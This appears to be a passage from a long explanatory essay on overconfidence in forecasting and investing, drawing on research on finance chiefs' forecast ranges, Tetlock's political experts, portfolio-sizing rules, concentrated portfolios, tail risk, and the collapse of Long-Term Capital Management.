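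### Misreading the evidence

Some people take contrary evidence as support for what they already believe. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave the same studies on whether the death penalty deters crime to 24 students who favoured it and 24 who opposed it. Afterwards both groups said they held their original views more strongly. In 1991 Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology identical accounts of the Three Mile Island accident and of a false military alert. Among the supporters, 54% became more favourable and 7% less so, while 45% of the opponents became more hostile and 7% less so. Rabin and Schrag, who review these experiments, add that a later study of the death-penalty result was more mixed.

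It can be reasonable to interpret evidence in the light of what one already believes. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who reasonably gives a strong student the benefit of the doubt on an unclear exam answer. She makes a mistake if she then treats the good mark as new evidence that the student is strong. Similarly, a sales manager who trusts his forecast may reasonably blame one weak month on the weather, but he can't then count that month as evidence that the forecast is right.

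Rabin and Schrag built a model to see where this error leads. In it, a person starts out thinking two hypotheses, A and B, are equally likely, and then receives a series of independent signals. Each signal points to the true hypothesis with probability *θ*, which is greater than one half. Once the person leans towards one hypothesis, there is a probability *q* that they misread any signal against it as a signal for it. They never misread a signal that agrees with them, and they don't know that they misread any. Otherwise they follow Bayes' rule exactly.

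On average such a person is overconfident, because some of the evidence they count as support contradicts their view. More surprisingly, they may never discover their mistake. Suppose B is true but the person leans towards A. They will see a signal as favouring A if it does, with probability 1 − *θ*, or if it favours B and they misread it, with probability *qθ*. If *θ* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, these add up to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Six signals in ten favour B, but the person sees seven in ten as favouring A, so each new signal tends to make them surer of the wrong answer. With these numbers, about 34% of people would become almost certain of A however much evidence they received, whereas nobody would without the misreading.

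People don't have to misread contrary evidence very often for a false belief to grow stronger. This tends to happen when *q*, the share of contrary signals they misread, is greater than 1 − 1/(2*θ*), where *θ* is the probability that each signal is right. If each signal is right 60% of the time, misreading more than one contrary signal in six is enough. If each is right 90% of the time, it takes more than four in nine. Long-range economic forecasting is closer to the first case, because one good or bad quarter reveals little about the next ten years.

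The model implies that people who have recently changed their minds probably have more support for their new view than they realise, because they spent most of their time misreading the evidence for it. If a manager who argued for electric cars for years has just come to doubt them, her doubts may deserve more weight than she gives them.

Rabin and Schrag simplify by assuming that *q* stays the same, although a real person would probably misread more when they are surer. Still, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found signs of the same process in an experiment on financial advice. Their results supported models in which people take unclear signals as confirmation of what they already believe. This reinforced clients' first impressions of an adviser and changed how much they were willing to pay.

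### How finance chiefs revise after a miss

Many finance chiefs in the Duke survey answered more than once, so researchers could see how each responded after the market outcome fell outside their range. Boutros and colleagues compared 4,643 pairs of forecasts made a year apart. After a miss, executives widened their next 80% range by an average of about 2.0 percentage points, from 12.3 points, but a range based on the historical record would have been about 40 points wide. About half of those who missed widened their range, and their new ranges contained the outcome 29% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest.

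The executives whose ranges were too narrow to begin with learned the least. Boutros and colleagues sorted them by the average width of their first four ranges, and then looked at how they reacted to later misses:

| Average width of first four ranges | Widening after a miss | As a share of the previous width |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 0.3 points | 3.2% |
| 10 to 20 points | 1.5 points | 8.4% |
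| Over 20 points | 7.4 points | 23.7% |

The 0.3-point figure in the top row is too small to distinguish from zero. Executives also reacted less to a miss as they gained experience. They widened their range by about 3.0 points after missing on their first response to the survey, but by the ninth response a miss had no effect.

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much the executives should have learned. An executive whose 80% ranges are accurate will miss 20% of the time, while one whose ranges contain the outcome only 30% of the time will miss 70%. Each miss is therefore 3.5 times more likely if the ranges are too narrow, and three independent misses in a row are about 43 times more likely. After three such misses, someone who began 90% sure that their ranges were accurate should be only about 17% sure, but someone who began 99% sure should still be about 70% sure. Boutros and colleagues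 similarly explain that the executives who gave the narrowest ranges changed their beliefs least, probably because they held them most firmly.

After a hit, executives narrowed their next range by about 5.6 points, nearly three times the 2.0 points by which they widened it after a miss. If they kept to this pattern, their hit rate would settle at 26%, where the narrowing after hits offsets the widening after misses. To settle at 80%, they would have to widen a range after a miss by four times as much as they narrowed it after a hit.

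The 26% is only a rough guide, because it comes from figures that adjust for differences between executives and between survey dates. The unadjusted changes were about +1.6 and −2.7 points, which would balance at a hit rate of 37%. Also, a forecaster who happens to give an unusually wide range is more likely to be right, and would probably give a narrower one next time anyway. *The Dynamics of Overconfidence* (2010) found that another group of stock-market forecasters widened their ranges after failure as much as they narrowed them after success. Equal adjustments would lead to a hit rate of 50%, whatever probability the ranges were meant to have. Experience in the market made these forecasters more overconfident.

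### Political experts and their explanations

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions offered three possible futures, such as no change, more of something or less of it, and the experts gave each a probability. Tetlock compared more than 80,000 of these probabilities with what happened. As a group, the experts did worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends.

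The experts' accuracy depended most on how they thought. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had used them for writers who know one big thing and writers who know many things. Hedgehogs explained most events with one central idea and applied it with confidence. Foxes drew on several ideas, expected exceptions and changed their minds more easily. They were more accurate and better calibrated than hedgehogs. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they had the most material for building a convincing story. The experts whom the media consulted most also tended to be more overconfident, which fits the earlier evidence that confident advisers attract more customers.

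Tetlock also tested whether the experts followed Bayes' rule. Before some events, he asked them how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He used their answers to calculate how much the outcome should change their beliefs. Experts whose forecasts came true changed their beliefs by roughly the right amount. Those whose forecasts failed, especially hedgehogs, changed their beliefs much less than they should have.

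The experts explained failed forecasts in several ways. Some said that their forecast would still come true and only the timing was off. Others said that it had almost come true. For example, some who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union argued that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Experts also blamed shocks that nobody could have foreseen, said that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or argued that their mistake had been wiser than the opposite one. Any of these explanations may be true in a given case. But experts whose forecasts succeeded rarely said that they had almost been wrong. Because they considered near misses mainly when a forecast had failed, their explanations protected their existing beliefs.

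### When forecasters revise too much

Professional economists often revise their forecasts too much, so stubbornness is not the only problem. If a forecaster uses her information well, nobody should be able to predict her error from her latest revision. But if she raises her inflation forecast from 2% to 3%, and inflation after such revisions averages only 2.7%, she is revising too far. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found this pattern in American inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and in forecasts of other variables and of the euro area. The average of all the forecasts, however, moves too little.

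Both can happen at once if forecasters put too much trust in information that only they have. For example, suppose inflation is going to be one point higher than two economists expected. Each has a private clue that is right on average but very noisy, with errors that are typically twice as large as her uncertainty about inflation itself. Bayes' rule tells her to revise by only a fifth of what the clue suggests. If she thinks the errors are half as large as they really are, she will revise by a half:

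| | Private clue | Correct revision | Actual revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | +3 points | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Economist B | −1 point | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Average | +1 point | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Each economist moves her forecast two and a half times as far as she should, and A overshoots. The errors in their clues cancel out, so the average clue is exactly right, but the average forecast moves only half as far as it should.

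Adam and colleagues estimated that economists in the survey underestimate the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five. The researchers could separate private from public information because the survey form shows the latest official figures beside the spaces for the forecasts, so the economists could hardly have missed them. For most variables and most forecast horizons, the economists overreacted to whatever the official figures did not explain. They also underreacted to the official figures themselves for most variables, and always stayed too close to their own earlier forecasts. Overconfidence in private information would also explain why they stayed too close, since someone who trusted her past clues too much will also trust the forecast she based on them too much.

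Broer and Kohlhas found that forecasters overreacted to some public signals, including the previous average forecast, and underreacted to others. They tested several strategic explanations, such as forecasters exaggerating their revisions to stand out from rivals, and none fitted the data. Forecasters who were only being strategic would either make the best use of public information or overreact to all news.

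So the finance chiefs were too slow to change the width of their ranges, and the economists moved their central figure too quickly. A company planner may make both mistakes. She might raise her sales forecast sharply after lunch with one enthusiastic customer, barely react to published figures for the whole industry, and keep the same narrow range around the new number.

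## How confidence in one outcome becomes a concentrated bet

Someone who sees little risk in an investment has good reason to put more money into it. An investor or manager whose range of expected outcomes is too narrow will therefore tend to commit too much, even if the central forecast is sound. Economists have two standard rules for sizing investments, and under both, a moderate error in confidence leads to a very large error in the amount committed. Most people adjust their investments to their beliefs much less than the rules imply, so real losses are usually smaller.

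### How much to put into shares

Suppose an investor divides her money between the stock market and a safe savings account. She puts a share *w* of it into the market, which she expects to beat the account by *m* a year. Her expected gain is then *w* × *m*. Against this she sets a penalty for risk, ½ × *A* × *w*² × *s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the market's returns and *A* is her risk aversion, a number for how much she dislikes risk. Because the penalty grows with the square of *w*, each extra dollar in shares adds more to it than the dollar before. She should stop when the next dollar would add as much penalty as gain, which happens at:

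*w = m ÷ (A × s²)*

*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) uses economist Robert Merton's 1969 version of the mean-variance rule. It notes that experimental estimates of people's risk aversion usually fall between 3 and 10.

Suppose the investor's risk aversion is 3 and she expects shares to beat the account by 3% a year. The actual standard deviation of annual returns during the Duke survey of finance chiefs was 17.1%, so she should put 34% of her money into shares. The finance chiefs' ranges implied a standard deviation of only 5.5%. If she believed that figure, she would put in 331%, borrowing $231 for every $100 of her own. Even with a risk aversion of 10, the same belief would lead her to put 99% of her money in shares instead of 10%.

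The table's last column gives her expected gain minus the risk penalty, using the true standard deviation of 17.1%. A value of +0.5% means that the investment is worth as much to her as a guaranteed extra 0.5% a year.

| Standard deviation she believes | Share she invests | Value to her per year |
|---|---|---|
| 34.2% (twice the truth) | 9% | +0.2% |
| 17.1% (the truth) | 34% | +0.5% |
| 12.1% | 68% | 0% |
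| 8.55% (half the truth) | 137% | −4.1% |
| 5.5% (finance chiefs) | 331% | −38% |

If she thinks the market is twice as risky as it is, she still gets nearly half of the possible benefit, but if she thinks it is half as risky, she loses eight times the full possible benefit. Overestimating returns by a factor of two would do less damage than underestimating risk by the same factor, because doubling her estimate of *m* only doubles the amount she invests, whereas halving her estimate of *s* quadruples it.

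An investor who borrows to hold 331% of her money in shares would lose everything if the market fell by about 30%, even before paying interest on the loan. Boutros and colleagues report that the market returned −47.2% in the year after the first survey of 2008.

### How much to stake on one bet

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, is a rule for someone who bets repeatedly and wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. The simplest case is a bet at even odds, in which a person either wins an amount equal to the stake or loses the stake. If they stake a fraction *f* of their wealth, a win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many rounds they win a share *p* of the time, so their wealth typically grows each round by a factor of:

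*(1 + f)^p × (1 − f)^(1 − p)*

This is largest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. Someone with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20% of their wealth, and someone with a 90% chance should stake 80%. (The mean-variance rule with a risk aversion of 1 gives almost the same answer for the 60% bet, 21%.)

Now suppose the true chance is 60%, but people hold different beliefs about it and each follows the rule:

| Chance they believe | Stake | Growth per round | $100 after six wins and four losses |
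|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | $100 |
| 55% | 10% | +1.5% | $116 |
| 60% | 20% | +2.0% | $122 |
| 65% | 30% | +1.5% | $116 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.2% | $98 |
| 80% | 60% | −8.1% | $43 |
| 90% | 80% | −25.3% | $5 |

Someone who is five percentage points too sure grows their wealth about as quickly as someone who is five points too cautious. When the error is larger, overly cautious people at worst don't bet and keep their $100, but overconfident people can lose almost everything, even on a bet that is in their favour.

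Someone who stakes too much on each bet can lose money over time even when the odds favor them, because a large loss is hard to win back. If a person stakes 80% of $100 on an even-money bet and loses, they have $20. If they keep staking 80%, they would have $36 after one win, $65 after two and $117 after three, so they need nearly three wins to make up for each loss. With a 60% chance of winning, they get only 1.5 wins per loss on average. Someone who stakes 20% each time needs about 1.2 wins to make up for a loss, so they come out ahead over time.

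The average result hides the risk of a large stake. A person who stakes 80% each round has an expected gain of 16% a round, while someone who stakes 20% has an expected gain of 4%. But a few people with long winning streaks account for most of the larger stake's average. After ten rounds, only 17% of those who stake 80% have more than they started with, compared with 63% of those who stake 20%. A manager who looks only at expected returns would prefer the larger stake.

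The few whose bets succeed may also look unusually skilled. Ben-David and colleagues cite a model by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers who take large risks either reach the top or lose their jobs, while more cautious managers end up in the middle. If the model is right, the people who decide on a company's largest investments may be more overconfident than its other managers.

Few real decisions are this simple. A company that builds one factory a decade faces a different bet each time and rarely knows the odds. But it still makes one large commitment after another, and each time it can invest only the money it has after the previous one.

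### Investors who own only a few companies

Many private investors hold concentrated portfolios. Goetzmann and Kumar (2001), in *Equity Portfolio Diversification*, studied more than 40,000 accounts at a large American discount brokerage from 1991 to 1996. The average investor owned shares in four companies, and more than a quarter owned shares in only one. In any month, only 5% to 10% of investors owned shares in more than ten.

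Goetzmann and Kumar thought it unlikely that these were small accounts kept for fun while people's savings were somewhere safer, because the average account was worth about 79% of its owner's annual income. People with few shares did not make up for it by holding more in mutual funds, and the shares they chose were more volatile than those of diversified investors. Goetzmann and Kumar's *Why Do Individual Investors Hold Under-Diversified Portfolios?* (2005), which covers more than 60,000 investors, reports that concentration was worse in retirement accounts, which few people keep for fun.

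The link with overconfidence is weaker. Investors who traded more often held shares in fewer companies and earned less for the risk they took, and Goetzmann and Kumar treated frequent trading as a sign of overconfidence. But their brokerage records contained trades, not forecasts, so they could not check whether these investors' forecast ranges were too narrow. Someone may also trade often because they enjoy it, or own few companies because they buy only familiar names. Many investors who did own several companies chose shares that tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that they misunderstood how diversification works, whether or not they were overconfident. In the published version of the study, Goetzmann and Kumar (2008) add that a small group concentrated their money because they had better information, though concentration cost most investors money.

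The cost of concentration depends on what investors could have earned otherwise. *The Aggregate Cost of Equity Underdiversification* uses data on the complete share portfolios of all private investors in Denmark, excluding retirement savings. Its baseline estimate is that these investors could have raised their expected return by up to three percentage points a year, at no extra risk, by diversifying their concentrated portfolios. Overconfidence may account for only part of this cost, because the estimate covers concentration from every cause.

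### Why most portfolios respond only weakly to beliefs

Giglio and colleagues matched 46,419 survey responses from 2017 to 2020 by clients of Vanguard, a large American fund manager, with the clients' accounts, which held $520,000 on average. Investors who expected the market to return one percentage point more over the next year had only about 0.7 points more of their money in shares. The mean-variance rule implies a difference of 6.25 points, assuming a risk aversion of 4 and a standard deviation of 20%.

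The result held up when Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues extended the survey to June 2025 in *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* (2025). With 109,506 responses, the figure was 0.65 points.

Extreme risk aversion can't explain such a weak response. An investor would need a risk aversion of 36 to respond by only 0.7 points, and someone that cautious would hold hardly any shares, but the average respondent had about two thirds of their money in shares. Careless or imprecise answers explain some of the gap, because they make any link between beliefs and behaviour look weaker than it is. Correcting for them raised the response to about 1.2 points, still far below what the rule implies.

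Most of the rest seems to come from inertia. Many people rarely look at their accounts, want to avoid the tax on selling, or leave their retirement savings where their employer first put them. Among Vanguard clients whose employers enrolled them automatically, 89% still had everything in the default investment a year later. When investors' beliefs changed, they were no more likely to trade, but if they did trade, the change influenced whether they bought or sold and how much.

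More confident investors' shareholdings varied more with the returns they expected. Those who said they were "extremely confident" in their answers had about 1.4 percentage points more in shares for each extra point of expected return, compared with 0.8 for those with little confidence. The figure was about 3.6 among extremely confident investors who also traded often, checked their accounts frequently and managed their own tax-advantaged accounts. That is much closer to the rule, although the margin of error is wide. It is also only a correlation, and these investors may differ from the others in ways the survey did not measure.

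Investors' beliefs about how much returns vary had little relation to what they held, which is the finding most relevant to overprecision. The probability they gave to a very large fall was more closely related to their holdings. This is evidence against the idea that narrow forecast ranges lead private investors to hold more shares, at least through the simple formula.

These investors were much less overconfident than the finance chiefs, though. On average they put a 70% chance on a one-year return between −10% and +30%, and returns fell in that range in 66% of years from 1927 to 2014. A finance chief with an average forecast and an implied standard deviation of 5.5% would put that chance above 99%. The Vanguard form listed five possible ranges of returns, including very bad and very good ones, which may have reminded people to give them some probability. Few of the investors could easily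 borrow to invest, so even someone with extreme beliefs could not have put 331% into shares.

The typical Vanguard respondent also traded less, replacing 0.9% of their portfolio a month, compared with 2.5% at the brokerage that Goetzmann and Kumar studied. Within the Vanguard survey, people who traded heavily responded to their beliefs more than twice as strongly as those who hardly traded. Overconfidence could therefore matter more among active share-pickers than Giglio and colleagues' average suggests. Professional investors also respond more strongly. In one study cited in the 2025 review, funds that expected an extra percentage point of long-term return from American shares held 2 to 4 percentage points more of them.

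Inertia protects people from acting on overconfident beliefs, but it protects them less when they have to decide how large a factory to build, because there is no default size.

### An experiment with stock forecasts

In *Confidence, Overconfidence, and Exposure in Financial Market Decisions*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) observed both the beliefs and the bets of the same people. In early 2026, they asked 402 Americans to forecast how the share prices of 25 large companies would move over the next week. For each company, participants chose one of five ranges for the price change and saw how often it had fallen in each range over the past 100 weeks. It had fallen in the middle range 22% of the time and in each of the two most extreme ranges 19% of the time.

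Participants could earn $1 for each correct forecast or, after making all 25, accept a fixed $5.75 instead. Someone who always chose the middle range could expect about $5.50, so the fixed payment was slightly better unless a person could predict share prices. But the median man expected to get 12 forecasts right and the median woman 10, when luck alone would give about five, and 97% of participants overestimated their score.

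Filiz and colleagues scored each person's boldness, with the lowest scores going to those who took the fixed payment and the highest to those who kept forecasting extreme price changes. People who expected to get more forecasts right tended to be bolder, with a rank correlation of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between boldness and overconfidence (the expected number of correct forecasts minus the actual number) was only 0.08.

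The link with concentration was weaker still. Participants also picked an investment for the week, either a single company or a mix of two, four or six. They earned a bonus if their return, relative to how much the price varied, was in the top half of the group, a rule that favoured the broader mixes. People who expected to get more forecasts right were slightly more likely to choose a concentrated investment (a correlation of 0.07), but only among women. Overconfidence was unrelated to the choice (a correlation of 0.005).

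Confident people chose more boldly partly because they were acting sensibly on what they believed. Anyone who expected to get 12 forecasts right should have turned down $5.75. Filiz and colleagues measured confidence but did not try to change it, so they can't show that it caused the bold choices. They also asked about confidence after people had made their forecasts and chosen how to be paid, and someone who has just turned down a guaranteed payment may exaggerate their chances to justify that choice.

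The experiment mainly measured overestimation and did not ask for ranges, so it is weak evidence about overprecision in either direction. The sums were also tiny, and people might diversify more carefully with their savings.

### Companies run by overconfident managers

A finance chief who underestimates risk may invest too much, for the same reason as the investor in the first example, and may borrow too much because she overestimates the company's ability to repay. According to Ben-David and colleagues, the narrow ranges that finance chiefs gave for their own firms' projects implied an average standard deviation of 5.3%, compared with a volatility of 36.5% for listed companies' returns on invested capital.

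To test whether overprecision affected company decisions, Ben-David and colleagues matched about 2,500 survey responses with the accounts of listed American firms. They measured each finance chief's overprecision separately from one-year and ten-year stock market forecasts, and controlled for size, profitability, industry and other company characteristics. They also distinguished narrow forecast ranges from optimism about the average return.

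| Company decision | Average | Change with one-year overprecision | Change with ten-year overprecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual investment, as a share of assets | 8.7% | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.6 points |
| Debt, as a share of assets | 22.5% | +1.3 points | +0.5 points (not significant) |

Each change is the difference associated with a finance chief being one standard deviation more overprecise. All four are in the expected direction, but only two are statistically significant, and they come from different measures. Even these are modest, at about 7% more investment and 6% more debt than average. It isn't surprising that a company's spending changes less sharply than the mean-variance rule implies, because its board, lenders and other executives can resist a finance chief's plans.

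This correlation could arise because companies that plan to expand choose confident finance chiefs. Ben-David and colleagues therefore compared investment in the two years before a new finance chief arrived with investment in the two years after. Investment rose by 0.7 points more for each standard deviation of ten-year overprecision. This is consistent with the finance chief causing the increase, but a board that has already decided to expand may hire someone who shares its confidence. The researchers found no clear change in investment using the one-year measure, and no clear change in debt. They concluded that they could not establish cause.

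In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they kept a large personal stake in their company when they could have reduced it. Most chief executives would do better to spread their savings, because their salary and reputation already depend on the company. Malmendier and Tate found that investment depended more on available cash at companies run by overconfident executives. They argue that these executives overestimate the returns on their projects and think outside investors undervalue the company, so they spend freely when they have cash and hold back when they would have to raise it.

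Chief executives who keep shares in their own company are risking real money, so their choice is better evidence of their beliefs than a survey answer. But it could reflect optimism, inside knowledge or a wish to reassure shareholders, as well as excessive certainty (overprecision). Ben-David and colleagues describe it as an indirect measure of how far chief executives think they are better than average, which is overplacement rather than overprecision.

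According to Boutros and colleagues, José Barrero used an economic model to show that managers with narrow forecast ranges can reduce the value of their firms, at a sizeable cost to the economy. A model can separate the effect of narrow ranges from all other differences between companies, but the accuracy of its cost estimate depends on its assumptions about how managers make decisions.

Randomised experiments provide the most direct evidence that beliefs cause company decisions, and Giglio and colleagues describe some of them in a 2025 review. In New Zealand, researchers told a random group of firms the central bank's inflation target. Those that had expected high inflation lowered their forecasts, then cut investment by 2% and employment growth by 3% relative to similar firms that weren't told. In Italy, giving firms recent inflation figures also changed their prices, borrowing and employment.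 Because the firms given the information were chosen at random, differences between firms can't easily explain the results.

However, these experiments changed firms' central forecasts of inflation and did not set out to change how sure the firms were. To test overprecision the same way, researchers could show a random group of finance chiefs how often their past ranges had missed the actual outcome, check whether their new ranges were wider, and compare how much their companies invested and borrowed with how much other companies did.

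## How extreme outcomes drop out of the plan

A forecaster whose range is too narrow underestimates the chance of an ordinary bad year by a little and the chance of a disaster by a lot. The outcomes that could ruin a company or a fund therefore disappear from its plans first, even if its central forecast is sound.

### Small errors in spread, huge errors in the tail

Suppose stock-market returns average 5% a year and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The table compares the finance chiefs' implied standard deviation of 5.5% with the actual one of 17.1%.

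| Return over the year | Chance if the standard deviation is 5.5% | Chance if it is 17.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 18% | 39% | 2 |
| −10% or worse | 0.3% | 19% | 60 |
| −20% or worse | 0.0003% | 7% | 26,000 |
| −30% or worse | 0.00000001% | 2% | 200 million |

A return of −20% is 25 points below the average. If the standard deviation is 17.1%, that is about 1.5 standard deviations, and on a bell curve the chance of a loss at least that large is about 7 in 100. If the standard deviation is 5.5%, the same return is about 4.5 standard deviations below average, and the chance falls to about 3 in a million. Even someone who thinks the standard deviation is half its true size will put the chance of a 20% loss at about a fortieth of what it is.

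The bell curve itself makes disasters look too rare, because real returns have fat tails, with more extreme values than the curve predicts. Even with the correct standard deviation, the curve implies that a return as bad as the −47.2% that followed the first Duke survey of 2008 should occur only about once in 900 years. The Boston Fed's *Perils and Pitfalls in Risk Management* examined monthly returns on large American shares and government bonds from 1926 to 1997, and found almost twice as many extreme losses as the curve predicts.

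The gap can be far wider for the largest moves. In GlobalCapital's *Taking the Tiger by the Tail*, the bell curve implies that the dollar's largest one-day fall against the yen, 5.5%, should happen once in 10 million years. A generalised Pareto distribution, which is designed to fit extreme values, gives once in 19 years. Neither figure is exact, since analysts have few extreme days to work with, but the bell curve's estimate is not a sound basis for planning.

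### Planning on the average

A plan based on the average outcome can fail even if the average is right. The automated plant from the first example costs $180,000 a day to run and earns $10,000 a unit. If demand is equally likely to be 17, 29 or 41 units a day, the company might expect to sell 29 a day on average and build the plant to make no more than that.

| Demand per day | Daily result if the plant could meet any demand | Daily result if it can make only 29 |
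|---|---|---|
| 17 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| 29 | +$110,000 | +$110,000 |
| 41 | +$230,000 | +$110,000 |
| Average | +$110,000 | +$70,000 |

With no limit on output, good days make up for bad ones, and the average result equals the result at average demand. With the limit, bad days cost just as much but good days bring nothing extra. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If *f*(*x*) is the result when demand is *x*, and the graph of *f* bends downwards, then:

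*average of f(x) ≤ f(average of x)*

The shortfall grows as the range of possible demand widens. If demand were equally likely to be 5, 29 or 53, average demand would still be 29, but the average result would drop to $30,000.

For long projects, the average may also leave out the worst cases. About 40% of the curriculum teams that Seymour Fox recalled for Kahneman never finished. A planner who budgeted for the average time taken by the teams that did finish would not have allowed for the most expensive outcome, which was paying for years of work and getting nothing.

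### Why borrowing makes a loss permanent

An investor who has borrowed may have to sell before prices recover, while one without debt can wait. Suppose a fund has $4 of its own money and $96 of loans, so it holds $100 of assets, 25 times its capital. If prices fall by 2%, it has $98 of assets and only $2 of capital, or 49 times its capital. To get back to 25 times, it has to sell $48 of assets. If prices then return to where they started, its capital recovers only to about $3, a quarter less than it began with. If prices had fallen by 4%, it would have had no capital left.

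Forced sales also push prices down further. *How to Lose Money in the Financial Markets* gives the example of 19 October 1987, when some investors' strategy was to sell stock-index futures as the market fell. They could not sell fast enough, and the futures fell 29% that day, compared with 22% for the shares in the index.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began trading in 1994. Its partners included star bond traders from the investment bank Salomon Brothers and two economists, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who later won the Nobel prize. The fund looked for small differences between the prices of similar assets and bet that the differences would shrink. Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle (1998), in *How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital*, describe a trade in which the fund bought $2 billion of 29½-year US government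 bonds and bet against $2 billion of slightly more expensive 30-year bonds. The fund put up only $12 million of its own capital and made $25 million six months later.

The fund returned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it gave $2.7 billion back to investors but apparently kept its positions the same size. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a US government report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, found that the fund held over $125 billion of assets at the end of August 1998. That was more than 25 times its capital at the start of the year, and about 54 times the $2.3 billion it had left by then.

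On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts, and investors around the world rushed into the safest assets. Four days later LTCM lost 12% of its capital in a day. Eric Rosenfeld, one of the partners, told Reeder in *Inside Long Term Capital* that the fund's worst previous daily loss was about 1.5%. The fund had thousands of positions in many countries, and its partners expected gains on some to offset losses on others. But the Working Group found that most of them amounted to the same bet, that the extra return investors demanded for holding riskier or less easily sold assets would shrink; instead, that extra return grew everywhere at once.

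LTCM then had to sell, but its positions were so large that selling them moved prices against it. Its lenders also became more cautious. Rosenfeld describes bonds that would lose money only if a hurricane hit southern Florida before November. They had been trading at about 105 cents on the dollar, but with no storm in sight, a lender valued them at 70 cents and cut its loan to match. The fund took a loss of 35 cents and had to find the cash. By 22 September the fund's capital had fallen to $600 million, according to *Case Study*, a timeline of the collapse. The next day 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The partners' own stakes fell from $1.6 billion to $30 million that year, Siconolfi and colleagues report.

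The partners may have been right about where prices would end up. Warren Buffett had offered to buy the fund's positions, and Rosenfeld calculates that Buffett would have doubled his money within a year. Rosenfeld is not a neutral judge, but the rescuers earned about 10% on the money they put in. Some of the partners later ran a similar fund with much less borrowing. It lost 40% in the 2008 crisis, but it was able to sell everything and return the remaining money to its investors.

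When potential investors asked what could go wrong, LTCM's partners named a sudden flight to the safest securities. They nevertheless maintained that the fund was about as risky as investing in the S&P 500 without borrowed money. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, blames the fund's reliance on recent history and its concentration of risk. The partners gave too little weight to a flight to safety when they decided how much to borrow.

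### What happens when everyone leaves out the same risk

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models a market in which everyone overlooks an unlikely outcome. The possible outcomes are growth, a downturn and a recession, from most to least likely, and people consider only the two that seem most likely. Investors badly want safe assets, but there are too few government bonds, so banks create substitutes by promising fixed payments from a risky asset, such as a pool of mortgages.

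Suppose the asset will pay $120 in growth, $80 in a downturn and $50 in a recession (these numbers and the ones below are invented). Banks that considered all three futures could promise investors only $50. If nobody thinks about a recession, banks can promise $80, and both they and the investors believe the promise is safe. In a recession, investors would get 62.5 cents for each dollar promised.

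Now suppose the chances of growth, a downturn and a recession are 80%, 11% and 9%. Then mildly bad news arrives. The chance of such news is 45% if growth is coming, 60% if a downturn is coming and 80% if a recession is coming. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a recession rises from 9% to 14%. A recession is now slightly more likely than a downturn, so investors start to consider a recession and forget the downturn. Their estimate of the chance of a recession jumps from zero to 17%.

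Investors who wanted complete safety now try to sell. The banks would pay a fair price, but they can't buy the assets back if they have already tied up their money in creating more of them. The price can then fall to 62.5% of the price of a truly safe bond, even though the asset still has about a six-in-seven chance of paying in full. This can happen even if nobody has borrowed. If the banks had considered a recession from the start, they would have promised only $50, and the news would not have made the promise any less safe.

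The model makes the extreme assumption that investors care only about the worst outcome they can think of, but Gennaioli and colleagues report similar results with less fearful investors. The crash also doesn't depend on people exaggerating the risk once they notice it. One of the paper's historical examples is a type of mortgage security from the 1980s, which banks designed to withstand homeowners repaying their loans early at the pace seen in the past. When the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in the early 1990s, homeowners repaid faster than ever before, and even the best-protected securities lost much of their value.

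### The mortgage analysts' scenarios

Before the housing crash, many analysts considered the scenario that later ruined investors. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) examined what five large banks wrote about subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. One report, from August 2005, set out five paths for house prices. The paper does not name the bank that wrote it, but a passage quoted in *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* attributes the same scenarios to Lehman Brothers.

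| Scenario | House-price growth per year | Probability | Predicted loss on the mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% | 15% | 1% to 6% |
| Modestly aggressive | 8% | 15% | 1% to 6% |
| Base | 5% | 50% | 1% to 6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then 5% | 5% | 17.1% |

Over the next three years house prices did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario. By 2008 the expected losses on similar mortgages were between 17% and 22%, so the analysts' figure of 17.1% was about right. But they had given the scenario a probability of only 5% and did not discuss its consequences, although their own tables implied that even highly rated securities would be in trouble.

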